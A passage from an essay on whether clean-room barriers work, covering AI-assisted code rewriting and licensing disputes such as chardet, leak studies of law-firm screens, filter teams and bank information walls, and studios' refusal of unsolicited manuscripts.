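Exposure alone doesn't settle the legal question in Pilgrim's favour. Altai won even though the court assumed access. Blanchard also cites *Sony v. Connectix*, in which Connectix copied Sony's BIOS while developing its own product and still won on fair use, because the finished version contained no infringing material. But exposure took away Blanchard's easy defence that nobody had access, so he has to argue about similarity instead.

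Corbet explains why a token count can't settle that argument. If a model had translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, the similarity score would be tiny, but most people would say the translation derived from the original. Structure counts too, as it did in *Altai*, and it makes Blanchard's case stronger than his percentages suggest. The old chardet ran dozens of components side by side, each keeping a running estimate of how well the text fitted its encoding. The new one sends the text through twelve steps that either give an answer or eliminate candidates. He found the same general techniques in detectors from Google, IBM and Firefox, which suggests that the task calls for them, although IBM's drew on the same Mozilla research as chardet.

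Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the LGPL's third version, wrote in late March that he saw no basis for requiring version 7 to carry the LGPL. As far as he knew, nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected expression that survived in it. Fontana also said he would not have chosen the MIT licence.

His point has some force because both versions are public. Anyone who suspects copying in chardet can compare the files today, whereas Computer Associates needed years to learn what Altai had copied. On the published evidence, I think Fontana is probably right about the licence, so the program may be lawful. I think Pilgrim is also right that this was not a clean room, because the barrier failed.

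### Using two models

One proposed repair splits the work between two models. A strong model that has read everything writes the instructions, and a second model, trained only on text whose licences permit reuse, writes the code. Hanmongkolchai tried this in July 2025 on CanItEdit, a set of 105 Python editing tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro added comments to the starting code explaining what to change, and a smaller model then made twenty attempts at each task. These are the percentages of attempts that passed every test when the task description was detailed:

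| Model writing the code | Working alone | With Gemini's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 9.14% | 21.24% |
| StarCoder2 | 35.10% | 42.05% |
| Phi-4 | 54.71% | 68.67% |

Gemini alone scored 57.66%, so Phi-4 with help did better than its teacher. But Phi-4 is a poor candidate for the clean team, because Microsoft has not disclosed its training data. StarCoder2's data included code with no stated licence. Only Comma's developers restricted its training to openly licensed and public-domain text, and they warned that people often repost code online under the wrong licence. Comma therefore had the best claim to be unexposed, but it was also the weakest model. Hanmongkolchai accepts that this limits the method's practical use for now. A larger model trained on similar text might do better.

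The benchmark checked whether the code worked, not whether it resembled anyone else's. But Hanmongkolchai's sample outputs include what look like two small leaks.

One example involves the *Quake* function, which relies on an odd-looking constant, 0x5F3759DF. GPT-4o mini wrote instructions that mentioned a "magic number" without giving it. Working from those instructions, StarCoder2 filled in the exact constant, almost certainly from its own training. Comma got the same instructions and produced code that did not work. It may never have learned the trick, or it may have been too weak to use it.

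In the other example, the task was to check whether a password contains a special character. Gemini's comments suggested a variable name and gave an example list of fourteen characters. All three smaller models used that name and the same fourteen characters in the same order. These details were harmless, but a line of protected code could have passed through the comments in the same way, and the experiment had no monitor to stop it.

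A cheaper variant uses one strong model for both jobs and hides the source halfway through. *Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) had an agent describe what each part of a program did, then took the original away and had the agent rebuild the program from the descriptions. It did this for 282 repositories and tested whether software could trace the rebuilt programs to their sources. The best detector that could handle the full set scored 0.66 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. It picked the true source out of twenty candidates 22% of the time, but only about 1% of cases combined a correct pick with a similarity score above that of independently written programs in the same field.

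Hu and colleagues count every rewrite as derived and call the process laundering. The process is close to what Phoenix's two teams did with IBM's BIOS, except that one model does both teams' jobs. The detectors may have missed copying, or little protected material may have remained in the rewrites.

### ArtCraft and Asahi Linux

Closed software is a different case because a model has presumably seen much less of its source code in training. In October 2026 the developer Brandon Thomas attracted attention with ArtCraft, a set of free replacements for seven Adobe programs, reportedly built with Claude Opus 5.5. The project describes them as clean-room versions based on public specifications and observation of how Adobe's software behaves. Guadamuz (2026), in *Recreating Adobe*, notes that nobody yet knows whether that claim would survive scrutiny.

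Even without the source, a model can be exposed to a program's code by reading a decompiled version. When Guadamuz asked Claude about its abilities, it listed explaining decompiled code and rewriting the logic in another language. It also warned that it can't always tell whether its output resembles something from its training. As with chardet, an outsider would need the session logs to know what happened.

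The clones are also less complete than the publicity suggested. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that Thomas had projected roughly full parity with Adobe within a month, then told the forum Hacker News that the project was not close to ready. The project's roadmap listed it as 45% ready for real work. Harper's *AI Developer Behind Free Photoshop Clones Now Takes On Microsoft Office* (2026) reports that by mid-October he was extending it to programs resembling Microsoft Office.

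Blanchard knew of no court ruling on AI-assisted rewriting when he wrote his post in the spring. In October, Guadamuz was still discussing litigation as a possibility.

Some programmers have concluded that copyleft is finished. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats chardet as the model case of "copyleft laundering" and argues that licences on source code can't restrain people who can have any program rewritten on demand. But Asahi Linux, which adapts the Linux operating system to Apple's newer computers, announced in November that it was moving all its code from the MIT licence to the GPL, a stronger copyleft licence than the LGPL. In the announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), the project said people had taken unfinished code from its developers' personal copies and published it either without credit or "lazily rewritten with LLM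 assistance to obfuscate its origin".

The change has a drawback for honest users. OpenBSD, another free operating system, relies on Asahi's startup software to run on Apple machines, and Asahi originally chose the MIT licence largely so that such projects could use its code. The new licence gives Asahi a claim against anyone who builds a closed product on its code. But if the copier first uses a model to rewrite that code, Asahi will still have to show where the rewritten code came from.

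## How often do the walls inside law firms, prosecutors' offices and banks leak?

Nobody knows how often the walls inside law firms leak, because two lawyers talking in a lift leave no record like the transcript that shows which files a coding agent opened. Banks are easier to study because employees who want to profit from a secret usually have to trade on it, and researchers can look for those trades. The studies still disagree, partly because they looked for different kinds of leak and perhaps also because banks' walls have improved since the 2008 financial crisis.

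### Building an ethical wall

A law firm most often needs a wall when a lawyer changes jobs. Suppose a lawyer who spent two years defending a drug company joins the firm that is suing it. She knows which documents worry the company and how much it would pay to settle. Professional rules generally extend one lawyer's conflicts of interest to everyone in the firm, so hiring her could force the firm off the case. A wall, which American lawyers call a screen, lets the firm keep both her and the case.

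The firm should have the wall ready before she arrives, since one conversation over lunch could defeat it. Its computer staff lock her out of the folders for the case. She already knows the secret, but the files would show her what her new colleagues had missed. The firm also keeps the secretaries and junior lawyers who work with her off the case. She and the lawyers on the case each sign an undertaking not to discuss it. The firm then notifies her former client, who has the most to lose and may ask a court to step in.

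The California Lawyers Association's *Elements of Effective Ethical Screens* (2021) requires a firm to set up the screen promptly, ban communication across it and notify affected clients. The firm also can't give the screened lawyer any share of the fee, which removes one reason for that lawyer to help with the case. Whether a screen is effective also depends on the facts of each case.

### What courts and bar rules ask for

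The American Bar Association publishes model rules that each state adapts into binding ones. Since 2009, Model Rule 1.10 has let a firm screen a newly hired lawyer without the former client's consent. The firm must describe its screening procedures to that client in writing. If the client asks, the screened lawyer and a partner must certify at reasonable intervals that they have followed the procedures.

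States differ on whether a screen is enough. According to the D.C. Bar, a firm in Washington generally can't rely on one if the former client objects and the lawyer was in private practice when the conflict arose. New York traditionally disqualified the whole firm, as the New York State Bar Association's *Can Ethical Screens Resolve Conflicts of Interest?* explains. Downey Law Group (2011) found that even where screens are allowed, there was surprisingly little authority on how to set one up, and state rules often differed on what a screen must include.

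The leading English case, *Bolkiah v KPMG* (1999), involved accountants. KPMG had done confidential work on a lawsuit for Prince Jefri Bolkiah, a brother of the Sultan of Brunei and former chairman of the Brunei Investment Agency. The agency later asked KPMG to help investigate what had happened to its money, and the prince's dealings were likely to come up. KPMG accepted the work and put up a wall inside its forensic accounting department.

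The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ordered KPMG to stop. Lord Millett started from the assumption that "information moves within a firm" unless the firm takes special measures. A former client has to show that the firm holds relevant confidences, and the firm then has to prove that there is no real risk of a leak. A real risk must be more than fanciful but need not be substantial. Lord Millett doubted that KPMG could meet this test with a wall set up for the occasion inside a single department whose staff were used to working together. He thought a permanent wall between departments would be more likely to meet it.

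Prince Jefri did not have to prove that anyone had talked, and he probably could not have. The American rule deals with the same difficulty by making the firm report to the former client. Under either rule, a court can reject a wall because of how the firm built it, without any evidence of a leak. Khorasanee and McKenzie (2023), in *The Ethical Screen*, warn Canadian lawyers about this with *Ontario v. Chartis*, a case notorious for a law firm's poor attempt at a screen. We can therefore learn from such cases which precautions were inadequate, but not how often walls leak.

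### What surveys of lawyers can tell us

Few researchers have studied how screens work in practice. In *Screen Verité*, Pizzimenti (1997) examined whether the rules on screens match what happens in real firms. For her book *Tangled Loyalties* (2002), the sociologist Susan Shapiro interviewed lawyers at 128 Illinois firms about conflicts of interest. The firms, which she describes in *Everests of the Mundane*, ranged from large practices in downtown Chicago to the only law office in a small town.

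Shapiro could learn from interviews how firms look for conflicts and handle them. But interviews are a poor way to count leaks, because a lawyer who had passed on a client's secret would have little reason to admit it, and one who had revealed something by accident might not have noticed.

In a later article, *If it Ain't Broke…* (2003), she criticised the commission revising the American Bar Association's rules because it had relied on witnesses who had a stake in the outcome. Her Illinois data suggested that clients' secrets may be safer in places that allow screening without the client's consent. One possible reason is that a firm will want to find and announce its conflicts early if a screen would let it keep the case, but may prefer not to look very hard if it expects to have to give the case up.

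Nobody appears to have published a leak rate for law firms. Stanley Lamport, a Los Angeles lawyer who opposed a court decision favourable to screens, told the legal publisher BNA that he distrusted reports of their success because of the "absence of any means to prove a violation". His point is good, but it also applies to claims that screens fail. If a settlement offer is close to a company's secret limit, the opposing lawyer may have heard the figure or may have judged the case well.

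### Filter teams

When investigators seize a phone or laptop, they often pick up messages between its owner and a lawyer. Most of those messages are privileged, so the owner can keep them from the prosecution. A filter team of agents and prosecutors from outside the case goes through the files first. It typically searches for the names and addresses of known lawyers, sets aside whatever looks privileged and releases the rest.

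This is closer to filtering a model's training data than to screening a lawyer. The team has to find every guarded document in a large collection, and it passes along whatever it misses. A message from a lawyer who isn't on the search list can get through, and so can the owner's private note summarizing the lawyer's advice.

The US appeals court for the Sixth Circuit objected to this arrangement in *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2006). Prosecutors wanted their own filter team to be the first to review documents that a company was about to hand over. The court instead let the people claiming privilege review them first. It reasoned that the lawyers on a filter team also have an interest in the investigation, and that some of them will make mistakes or break the rules. It pointed to the prosecution of the Panamanian leader Manuel Noriega, in which a filter team had given investigators tapes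 of his conversations with his lawyers.

The judges also noticed a gap in the procedure: the owners could contest only the documents that the filter team had marked as possibly privileged. Any privileged document the team missed would go straight to the investigators unchecked. An automatic filter has the same gap if its developer reviews only the documents it removed.

A recent failure occurred at a later stage, in the case against the former FBI director James Comey. In September 2025 a grand jury indicted him for allegedly lying to Congress and obstructing its work. Investigators had gone back to files seized years earlier from Daniel Richman, a law professor and friend of Comey's who had also once been his lawyer. On 17 November the magistrate judge William Fitzpatrick ordered the government to give Comey's lawyers the grand jury records. He found that an FBI agent had testified to the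 grand jury after being exposed to information that might be privileged, and he called this highly irregular. He thought the agent should have left the investigation until the problem was resolved.

The government objected, and the trial judge put the order on hold. A week later another judge dismissed the case because the prosecutor who obtained the indictment had been unlawfully appointed. As a result, the courts never decided how much of the material was privileged or whether the agent's exposure had affected the indictment.

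These rulings show that filter teams do leak and how it happens. They don't show how often, because there is no ruling when a privileged email reaches an investigator and nobody objects.

### Do banks trade on their own advice?

The law professor Norman Poser made a similar complaint about banks in *Chinese Wall or Emperor's New Clothes?* (1988), shortly after the insider trading scandals of the 1980s. He noted that a wall can stop employees from misusing secrets and can also give the firm a legal defence if its traders happen to profit. He thought the evidence that walls stopped leaks was too weak to support the defence, and he suspected that the wall was only a "convenient fiction" at some firms.

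Researchers have since tried to test banks' walls with data on takeovers. When a company announces that it has agreed to be bought, its share price jumps by about 20% on average. If a bank's traders or fund managers buy the target's shares before the announcement more often when the bank is advising on the deal, information may have crossed the wall.

Bodnaruk, Massa and Simonov (2008), in *Do Investment Banks Advising on M&A Deals Misuse Confidential Information?*, describe a study of American takeovers between 1984 and 2003 that focused on the bidder's advisers. The blog post *Is Wall Street Trading Ahead of Deals They Are Advising?* (2008) reports the study's main comparison, which uses more than 1,600 deals and the quarterly filings in which large investors list their shares. In the last quarter before the announcement, large banks that were lead advisers to the bidder bought into the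 target, or significantly increased an existing stake, in just over 19% of deals, compared with 10.5% for other investment banks.

An investor who copied the advising banks' positions and bet against the other banks' positions would have earned 1.40% a month after adjusting for risk. Bidders paid an average of 36.5% above the market price when their own adviser held shares in the target, compared with 30.6% when it did not.

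If the advising banks would otherwise have bought at the same rate as the others, there were between eight and nine suspicious purchases for every hundred deals. But the banks may have differed in other ways. Reuter (2008), in *The Dark Role of Investment Banks in the Market for Corporate Control*, a set of comments on the study, pointed out that the study added together all the shares held anywhere in a banking group. For example, Merrill Lynch held 51,674 shares in the paper company Fort James on 30 June 2000, seventeen days before Georgia-Pacific, which Merrill was advising, made a bid for it. Merrill's index funds, which automatically buy shares in nearly every large company, could explain that holding. Reuter also suspected that the banks advising on the biggest deals were the most likely to have large fund businesses.

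Index funds explain owning a stake better than they explain suddenly increasing one, so Reuter's objection doesn't refute the 19% figure. But a quarterly filing can't show whether the bank bought before or after its advisers heard about the deal.

Information can also get out without anyone openly breaking a rule. Banks keep watch lists of shares their staff may not trade. As the lawyer Cydney Posner explains in *More Academic Studies*, bankers decide when merger talks are serious enough to report to the compliance department. If they wait, traders can buy the shares for a while without attracting much scrutiny. Deutsche Bank's narrow definition of research in process left a similar gap.

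Timothy Mooney studied banks that advised takeover targets, and the mutual funds belonging to those banks, using public data on 3,846 mergers and 10,803 funds. A bank's funds bought shares in about 22% of the targets the bank advised and 2% of those it didn't, according to *Confidential Information*, Thomas Jefferson University's interview about the study.

Part of this difference may be innocent, because a bank tends to advise companies in industries it knows well, and its fund managers may favour the same industries. But Mooney (2020), in *Pre-announcement merger trading by investment bank-affiliated mutual funds*, also found that funds linked to the target's adviser were more likely to sell their shares before a merger fell through, which a general preference for the industry would not explain. The linked funds were not simply following other mutual funds either. Fich, Lantushenko and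 Sialm, in *Institutional Trading Around M&A Announcements*, found that mutual funds as a group cut their holdings in future targets by 3.0% in the quarter before the announcement, while hedge funds raised theirs by 7.2%.

Mooney told the interviewer he was hesitant to call his findings a smoking gun. He said the data on mergers and fund holdings were too noisy to show that one thing had caused the other.

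### A study that found almost nothing

Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012), in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, used more detailed US data from 1997 to 2002. The data showed trades broker by broker, so they did not have to infer purchases from quarterly holdings. They tried several approaches and found little evidence that an investment bank's clients exploited its connections to companies it was advising on takeovers, lending to or helping to sell shares.

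The years they studied fall within the period that Bodnaruk and colleagues covered, so a change in the rules can't explain the difference. But they were testing for leaks to clients, and a bank that buys for itself need not tell its clients anything. Clients with a tip also have good reason not to trade through the bank that gave it to them, because an investigator would look there first.

*Do Financial Advisors Matter for M&A Pre-Announcement Returns?* (Betzer, Gider and Limbach, 2022) makes this argument about all studies that rely on disclosed trades. It cites Kenneth Ahern's research on prosecuted cases, in which a tip passed through three links on average before reaching the investor. Someone who hears about a merger from a banker's brother-in-law will therefore not appear in data on the bank's funds or clients.

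To get around this, Betzer and colleagues studied prices instead of traders. Across 5,316 American takeovers announced between 1990 and 2014, the target's shares rose by an average of 4.8% in the ten trading days before the announcement, beyond what market movements would explain. The researchers then tested whether the rise depended on which bank advised the bidder, after allowing for deal size, earlier rumours, the bidder's identity and much else.

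The size of the early rise varied by bank, with a gap of 3.9 percentage points between a bank a quarter of the way up the ranking and one three-quarters of the way up. Banks whose deals had seen the largest early rises in the previous two or three years tended to see them again. The researchers also assigned banks to deals at random 10,000 times, and the differences between the real banks were well outside the range this usually produced.

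The early rises also shrank by about a third of a standard deviation after the SEC brought an insider trading case against a bank's senior staff. Cases against junior staff made no significant difference. Some banks might specialise in deals that outsiders can easily guess, but it is hard to see why a prosecution would make those deals less predictable. This is therefore fairly good evidence that some of the rise comes from leaks. It does not show how many deals leaked, and the leaks may not have gone to the bank's own traders.

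### Leaks from one bank to another

A wall inside a bank separates its advisers from its own traders, but it does little to stop an adviser from calling a friend at another bank. Bittner, Fecht and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Communication among Banks*, studied this kind of leak using confidential, dated records of every trade, which German banks have to file with their regulator. They followed 37 banks trading with their own money around 3,052 takeovers between 2010 and 2016.

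Banks often make large corporate loans together, so the researchers measured how close a trading bank was to an adviser by the fraction of the adviser's loans it had joined in the previous year. They then compared purchases of the same stock on the same day by banks with closer and looser ties to the adviser.

Banks with ties to the target's adviser began buying more of the target's shares about three weeks before the takeover announcement. A bank whose tie was one standard deviation stronger bought 54% more over the final 30 days. Ties to the bidder's adviser had no significant effect, and neither kind of tie led banks to buy the bidder's shares, which usually gain very little from the news.

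This pattern fits the advisers' incentives. Early buying pushes up the target's price, so the bidder pays more, which suits the target's adviser and hurts the bidder's. The effects were also stronger in takeovers paid for in cash, where the potential profits were larger. The result held when the researchers controlled for how much each bank already invested in the target's industry, in case the well-connected banks were also the best informed.

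The study has no intercepted messages, so its evidence is circumstantial. The researchers also could not match the trades to insider trading investigations, because the records were anonymous. They found no sign in the advisers' own trading that the advisers had bought the target's shares, so the wall inside the advising bank may have held while information leaked to outsiders.

A 2025 study of corporate bonds found a similar pattern among insurance companies, according to Treasury & Risk. Insurers traded with better foresight before mergers when they were important customers of a bond dealer, especially if the dealer's bank was working on the takeover. In both studies, the bank had reason to want the business of the firms that did well.

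### A test that could have caught a leak

A study that finds no leak is convincing only if it would have detected one. *China Walls* (Lee, Nathan and Wang, 2024) includes a check for this. It uses records of about 20 million trades, nearly every trade in the Israeli shekel from January 2019 to March 2024. The large international banks in this market have a dealing arm, which trades with customers, and investment funds, which are walled off from the dealers. The wall is strict enough that the dealers traded a total of $5.51 with funds in their own groups over the whole period.

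The guarded knowledge is what a dealer learns from customers or works out for itself. A dealer that makes an exceptionally large trade probably knows something valuable. If it tells the bank's own fund, the fund is likely to trade more than usual that day. The researchers therefore compared the fund's trading volume with that of an unrelated fund, which would react to the same public news but would not hear from the dealer. They also ran the test in reverse, starting from large trades by funds.

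For the check, they ran the same comparison on outside firms that regularly did business with the party that made the large trade, leaving out any that traded with that party on that day or afterwards. They also looked at funds in the same group with no wall between them. The table gives the change in daily volume, in standard deviations, compared with unrelated firms.

| Who made the large trade | Whose volume they measured | Change that day |
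|---|---|---|
| Dealer | Funds in the same group, behind a wall | None detected; a rise above 0.53 is ruled out |
| Dealer | Outside funds that often trade with it | +0.76 |
| Fund | Dealers in the same group, behind a wall | None detected; a rise above 0.082 is ruled out |
| Fund | Outside dealers that often trade with it | +0.182 |
| Fund | Funds in the same group using other dealers, no wall | +1.80 |

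The last row is the most useful because it shows that firms in the same group react strongly to each other's large trades when no wall separates them. The lack of reaction between walled-off firms is therefore unlikely to mean that they had nothing to share. The second and fourth rows show that the test can also detect weaker contact between separate companies.

The result for funds rules out a leak as large as the one to favoured outside funds, but a leak half that size could have gone unnoticed. The result for dealers is more precise. Both are averages, so they could miss a single employee who passes on a secret twice a year. The study also looks at currency trading, where most information goes stale within days, so its results may not apply to secrets about mergers, which can last for months and make one person rich.

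Stricter rules may explain why the older studies found leakier walls. Rules introduced after the 2008 crisis added to the requirements for banks' walls, and the SEC and other regulators now routinely impose large fines for weak ones, even without evidence that anyone misused a secret. Typical walls now include separate entrances, soundproof barriers and recorded communications. Lee and colleagues list papers that found breached walls in the years before the stricter rules took hold, and none has data later than 2013. One exception is a study by Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber covering 2012 to 2017, which found that banks earned more on a company's shares after lending to it, though the new rules were still coming into force during those years.

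Together, the studies suggest that secrets crossed walls inside banks before the crisis and cross them less often now. The evidence for leaks to favoured outsiders is more recent and at least as strong. Regulators can require a bank to build an internal wall and can inspect it, but it is much harder for them to police every friendship between people at different firms.

### What the UK figures add

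The UK Financial Conduct Authority's market cleanliness statistic is the share of takeovers preceded by a suspicious price rise, whoever caused it. The regulator's *Market cleanliness statistics 2024/25* reports 37.8% for 2024, and the figure rose to 41.1% in 2025. With about 65 usable takeovers a year, that increase is roughly two deals, so it isn't evidence that leaks are becoming more common.

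A table in the FCA's *Market Cleanliness (MC) Statistics* shows a much steeper rise, from 25% in 2022 to 38% in 2024 (with no figure for 2023), mostly because the method changed in November 2024. Under the current method, the 2022 figure is 35.3%.

A tenth of clean deals look suspicious by chance. If we correct for this and assume that the method catches every deal with a real early rise, the 2025 figure would mean that about 35% of takeovers had one, and the 2024 figure about 31%. Some of those rises will still have innocent causes, such as press reports and good guesses.

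The FCA has two other measures, which give much lower numbers. The first is the share of price-sensitive announcements of all kinds that were preceded by unusual trading volume, which was 8.1% in 2025 (154 of 1,898). The second covers trades made just before such news by people who didn't normally deal in that share, traded heavily in the right direction and made a significant profit. These trades made up 5.5% of trading in those sensitive periods, which was only 0.5% of all trading. Leaks may therefore affect many takeovers while accounting for a tiny part of trading on the exchange.

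### How many people know

Even a group of careful people is likely to leak a secret if the group is large enough. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If each person has a 1% chance, the risk is 28% for 33 people and 60% for 90. To keep the risk for 33 people below 5%, each must leak less than about once in 640 secrets.

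These headcounts come from the FCA's *Market soundings in UK equity capital markets* (April 2026). In a market sounding, a bank about to sell a large block of shares privately asks investors whether they would buy. Investors who agree to hear the details are not allowed to trade the shares until the news is public. The FCA examined 50 quick share sales handled by five banks between January 2023 and June 2025. The banks approached an average of 33 investors per sale, and 87 in the largest case. Each investor is counted once but is often a firm where several people may learn the secret, so the number of people who knew was probably higher.

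The 1% figure is only an illustration, and the FCA's evidence suggests it may be too high for accidental leaks. Fifty sales with 33 investors each would involve about 1,650 approaches. If each approach had a 1% chance of leaking, we would expect around 16 leaks. The FCA asked the banks about accidental disclosures, by themselves or by the investors, and they reported none. But an investor who tipped off a friend on purpose would be unlikely to tell the bank, and the FCA did not assess whether the banks' controls worked. The banks' internal reviews did find missing and inaccurate records of soundings.

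The trading data are mildly reassuring. Volume in the affected shares fell by 13% on average during the soundings, while volume across the FTSE 350, an index of large and medium-sized British companies, rose by 5% on the same days. Volume would be expected to fall if the people who knew had stopped trading, as required, but the average would not reveal a small purchase by someone they had told.

People's chances of leaking are also unlikely to be independent. If the only danger were one stolen email that named the deal, telling 33 people would be no riskier than telling one, and the chance of a leak would stay at 1%. If no two of them ever leaked the same secret, the chance would reach 33%. Nobody has collected the facts needed to work out the true figure, but it's fairly clear that the risk rises with the number of people told. Betzer and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Acharya and Johnson,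 which found that a target's shares rose more before the announcement when more insiders were involved.

The FCA sets no limit on how many investors a bank may approach before launching a share sale, although it warns that the risk of a leak may grow with the number. It also found that when banks had approached more investors than average and received plenty of early interest, demand did not grow meaningfully after the launch. Some of those banks could probably have told fewer people and sold the shares just as well.

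## Does refusing to read manuscripts protect writers and studios?

Many film studios, publishers and record companies refuse to read unsolicited work, mainly because they fear that someone whose idea they turned down will see something similar in their next hit and sue. They can do without a stranger's work, whereas a bank has to learn a client's plans before it can advise on them, so it needs ethical walls between its departments.

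### How the policy works

Suppose a stranger mails a screenplay to a studio. The parcel goes to someone who has no part in choosing or writing films, often in the mailroom or the legal department. If the packaging shows that there's a screenplay inside, that person returns it unopened, with a form letter explaining that the studio doesn't accept unsolicited material. The studio keeps a copy of the letter and logs the sender, the date and the name of whoever handled the parcel.

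An idea in an email is harder to turn away, because the recipient has usually seen it before realising what it is. Recipients are usually told to stop reading, forward the message to a lawyer and say nothing about it to anyone who works on scripts.

Some companies will read a stranger's work if the sender first signs a release. The release typically acknowledges that the company may already be developing something similar and limits the sender's right to sue, but the company is still exposed to the idea. Many companies also accept scripts from literary agents, so even a strict policy tends to let in some outside work.

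Refusing unsolicited manuscripts takes little effort. Mailroom staff can reject everything from strangers without reading it, because the studio is willing to lose the good scripts along with the rest. Filter teams and AI developers, by contrast, have to examine their material to decide what to remove.

Reading everything would be risky even for an honest studio. As an invented example, suppose each screenplay has a one in a thousand chance of resembling a particular film closely enough to start an argument. A studio that read 3,000 unrelated screenplays before making the film would have about a 95% chance of having read at least one that resembled it that closely. A company that reads a great deal should therefore expect coincidences. Its writers can't safely rely on forgetting what they read, either, since an American court found that George Harrison had unconsciously copied an earlier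 hit.

In a copyright suit, a manuscript returned unread is evidence that the studio had no access to the work. If the court accepts that evidence, the studio may never have to argue about similarity. Refusing to read submissions also helps against "idea theft" claims, which Lowe Law, a Beverly Hills firm that represents writers, describes as a growing substitute for copyright suits. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, but a writer who pitches one on the understanding that the studio will pay for using it may have a contract. A studio that refused to hear the pitch can argue that it never agreed to pay.

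### When a package gets in anyway

Under the *corporate receipt* doctrine, a court may treat a work in one employee's possession as available to a colleague who allegedly copied it. Several US appeals courts have refused to infer access from "bare corporate receipt", because a tape on an accountant's desk would then count as access for every songwriter at the company. They require evidence that the work could plausibly have passed from the person who received it to the person accused of copying it.

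*Jones et al. v. Blige et al.* (Cole, 2009) concerned a package that got past Universal's policy against unsolicited material. In May 2001 James White, who managed a rapper, delivered a demo CD to a Universal executive who, White said, had told him to send it. The executive's secretary later returned it with a note that the company was "not accepting any unsolicited material". The original envelope was missing, so someone had evidently opened the package. That August, White heard Mary J. Blige's "Family Affair", which Universal released, and thought it copied a song on the CD.

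The executive's division only reissued old recordings. He and his secretary said they had not listened to the CD or passed it on, and neither had any known contact with the people who made Blige's song. White and his fellow plaintiff never questioned either of them under oath. Cole's court held that the plaintiffs had not shown a reasonable possibility of access, although it was wary of asking too much of plaintiffs who cannot see how a work moves inside a company.

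Universal also had better evidence than the secretary's note. A studio log and a dated recording showed that the producer Dr. Dre had created the core of the music in September 2000, about three months before White's producer began the beat for the other song. This evidence would have rebutted the claim about the music even if people at Universal had played the CD.

Courts have been just as strict when the recipient's job was to pass along new work. The plaintiff in a dispute over the song "Domino" had given his own song to a talent scout at Universal, and argued that a successful scout would have shared it. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Loomis v. Cornish* (2016), the Ninth Circuit found no link between the scout and the songwriters, who said they had never dealt with her. Cole also cites an earlier case in which a secretary at Columbia Pictures had received a script, and the judge refused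 to infer from this that Stephen King had access to it.

A careless reply can help link an unread submission to the people accused of copying it. John Jorgensen claimed that "My Heart Will Go On", the theme song of *Titanic*, copied one of his songs. He had sent tapes to a Sony vice president who reviewed touring budgets. The vice president said he had not listened to them and had probably thrown them away. But Jorgensen testified that over at least three years, the vice president or his assistants had repeatedly told him that his tapes had gone to the department that finds new talent. Sony admitted that this department had occasionally shown songwriters material it had solicited.

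In 2003 an appeals court decided that this was enough to keep the claim alive, so the assistants helped to keep Sony in court even if they were only being polite. The court asked for evidence about whether the *Titanic* songwriters had worked with Sony at the time. It dismissed Jorgensen's claim over a second song because the producer who received that CD had no known connection to its writers. Cronin, who reproduces the opinion with a commentary, considers the whole suit baseless and hears no real similarity between the songs.

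A policy alone may not protect a company. Defending another suit, Sony argued that its refusal to accept unsolicited songs ruled out access. Judge Cox, in *Opinion and Order*, declined to decide the point because the claim failed on other grounds. A written rule is some evidence of what employees normally do, but the executive in White's case had allegedly invited the package himself.

### Two shelved stories

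J. Michael Straczynski, who created the television series *Babylon 5*, talked with fans online while writing it. Early in the second season, he was working on a story about a monk who discovers that he was once a murderer and that a court had his memory wiped. A fan then asked, in essence, what would happen if someone on the show learned that he had been mind-wiped and used to be something awful.

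Straczynski put the script for "Passing Through Gethsemane" aside for about a year. He went back to it only after the fan gave him a notarised release explaining what had happened. He says he could never have made the episode if the fan had been less reasonable. B5 Books has since reprinted the release with his notes on the story.

Straczynski had not taken anything from the fan, since he already had the story. Mind-wiping was part of the show, and an attentive viewer could easily think of the same use for it. But a mailroom could not have protected him from a message in a public discussion he was reading himself. Posting an idea online does not automatically give everyone access to it in law, and Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit recently tightened what plaintiffs must allege about access through social media. Straczynski could hardly have argued that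 he lacked access, because he had read the post.

The fantasy writer Marion Zimmer Bradley had much more exposure to fans' writing. For about two decades she read stories that fans set in her fictional world, Darkover, and published many of them in anthologies. She read *Masks*, a short novel by a fan named Jean Lamb, and in 1992 offered Lamb money and a dedication for the right to use material from it in her next novel, *Contraband*. They could not agree on terms, and *Contraband* was never published.

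Accounts differ on nearly everything else. Coker (2011), in *The Contraband Incident*, writes that Lamb threatened to sue and that the publisher, DAW, became nervous and dropped the book. But Betsy Wollheim of DAW said the decision was Bradley's (Hines 2010, *Marion Zimmer Bradley vs. Fanfiction*). Lamb told Coker that the offer was a few hundred dollars in return for an agreement not to sue, with no indication of how much of her novel Bradley would use. Lamb said she had asked for more money or a shared byline unless Bradley clarified how much she would use. She also said Bradley could have used a few ideas for free.

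Bradley stopped reading fan fiction, and the editor of her newsletter told fans to send their magazines to Boston University, which kept Bradley's manuscripts. This protected her later books but could not help *Contraband*. In 1993 Bradley wrote that the novelist Mercedes Lackey, who had refused to read *Masks*, might finish *Contraband* after Bradley's death. Bradley planned to leave Lackey only the notes made before Bradley read Lamb's story. This would have been a small clean room, since neither Lackey nor the notes had been exposed to the story, but Coker could not confirm that Lackey ever received the notes.

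Hines, also a fantasy novelist, thinks Bradley's trouble came from reading fan fiction and then trying to buy one of the stories, not from allowing fans to write it. He lets fans write what they like about his characters but doesn't read any of it. This is easy for a novelist who can find ideas elsewhere, but Bradley's fans lost an editor who had helped some of them start careers.

### *Moana* and *Crave*

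In the early 2000s, the animator Buck Woodall tried to get *Bucky*, his story about a teenage surfer in Hawaii, to Disney. He gave an outline and sketches to Jenny Marchick, the stepsister of his brother's wife. She worked for a production company with offices on Disney's lot. According to Courthouse News' *Disney prevails in 'Moana' copyright trial* (2025), Marchick testified that she called the animation studio and learned that it did not take outside pitches. That policy did not stop her from helping Woodall meet an assistant in another part of Disney, its television animation division, but the assistant wasn't interested.

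Woodall sued in 2020, claiming that *Moana* copied his work. The judge found that he had waited too long to sue most of the defendants, leaving only the company that distributed the film on DVD as a defendant. She also thought the evidence about access to his work was uncertain enough to need a jury, as ArentFox Schiff's *Moana's Legal Odyssey* explains.

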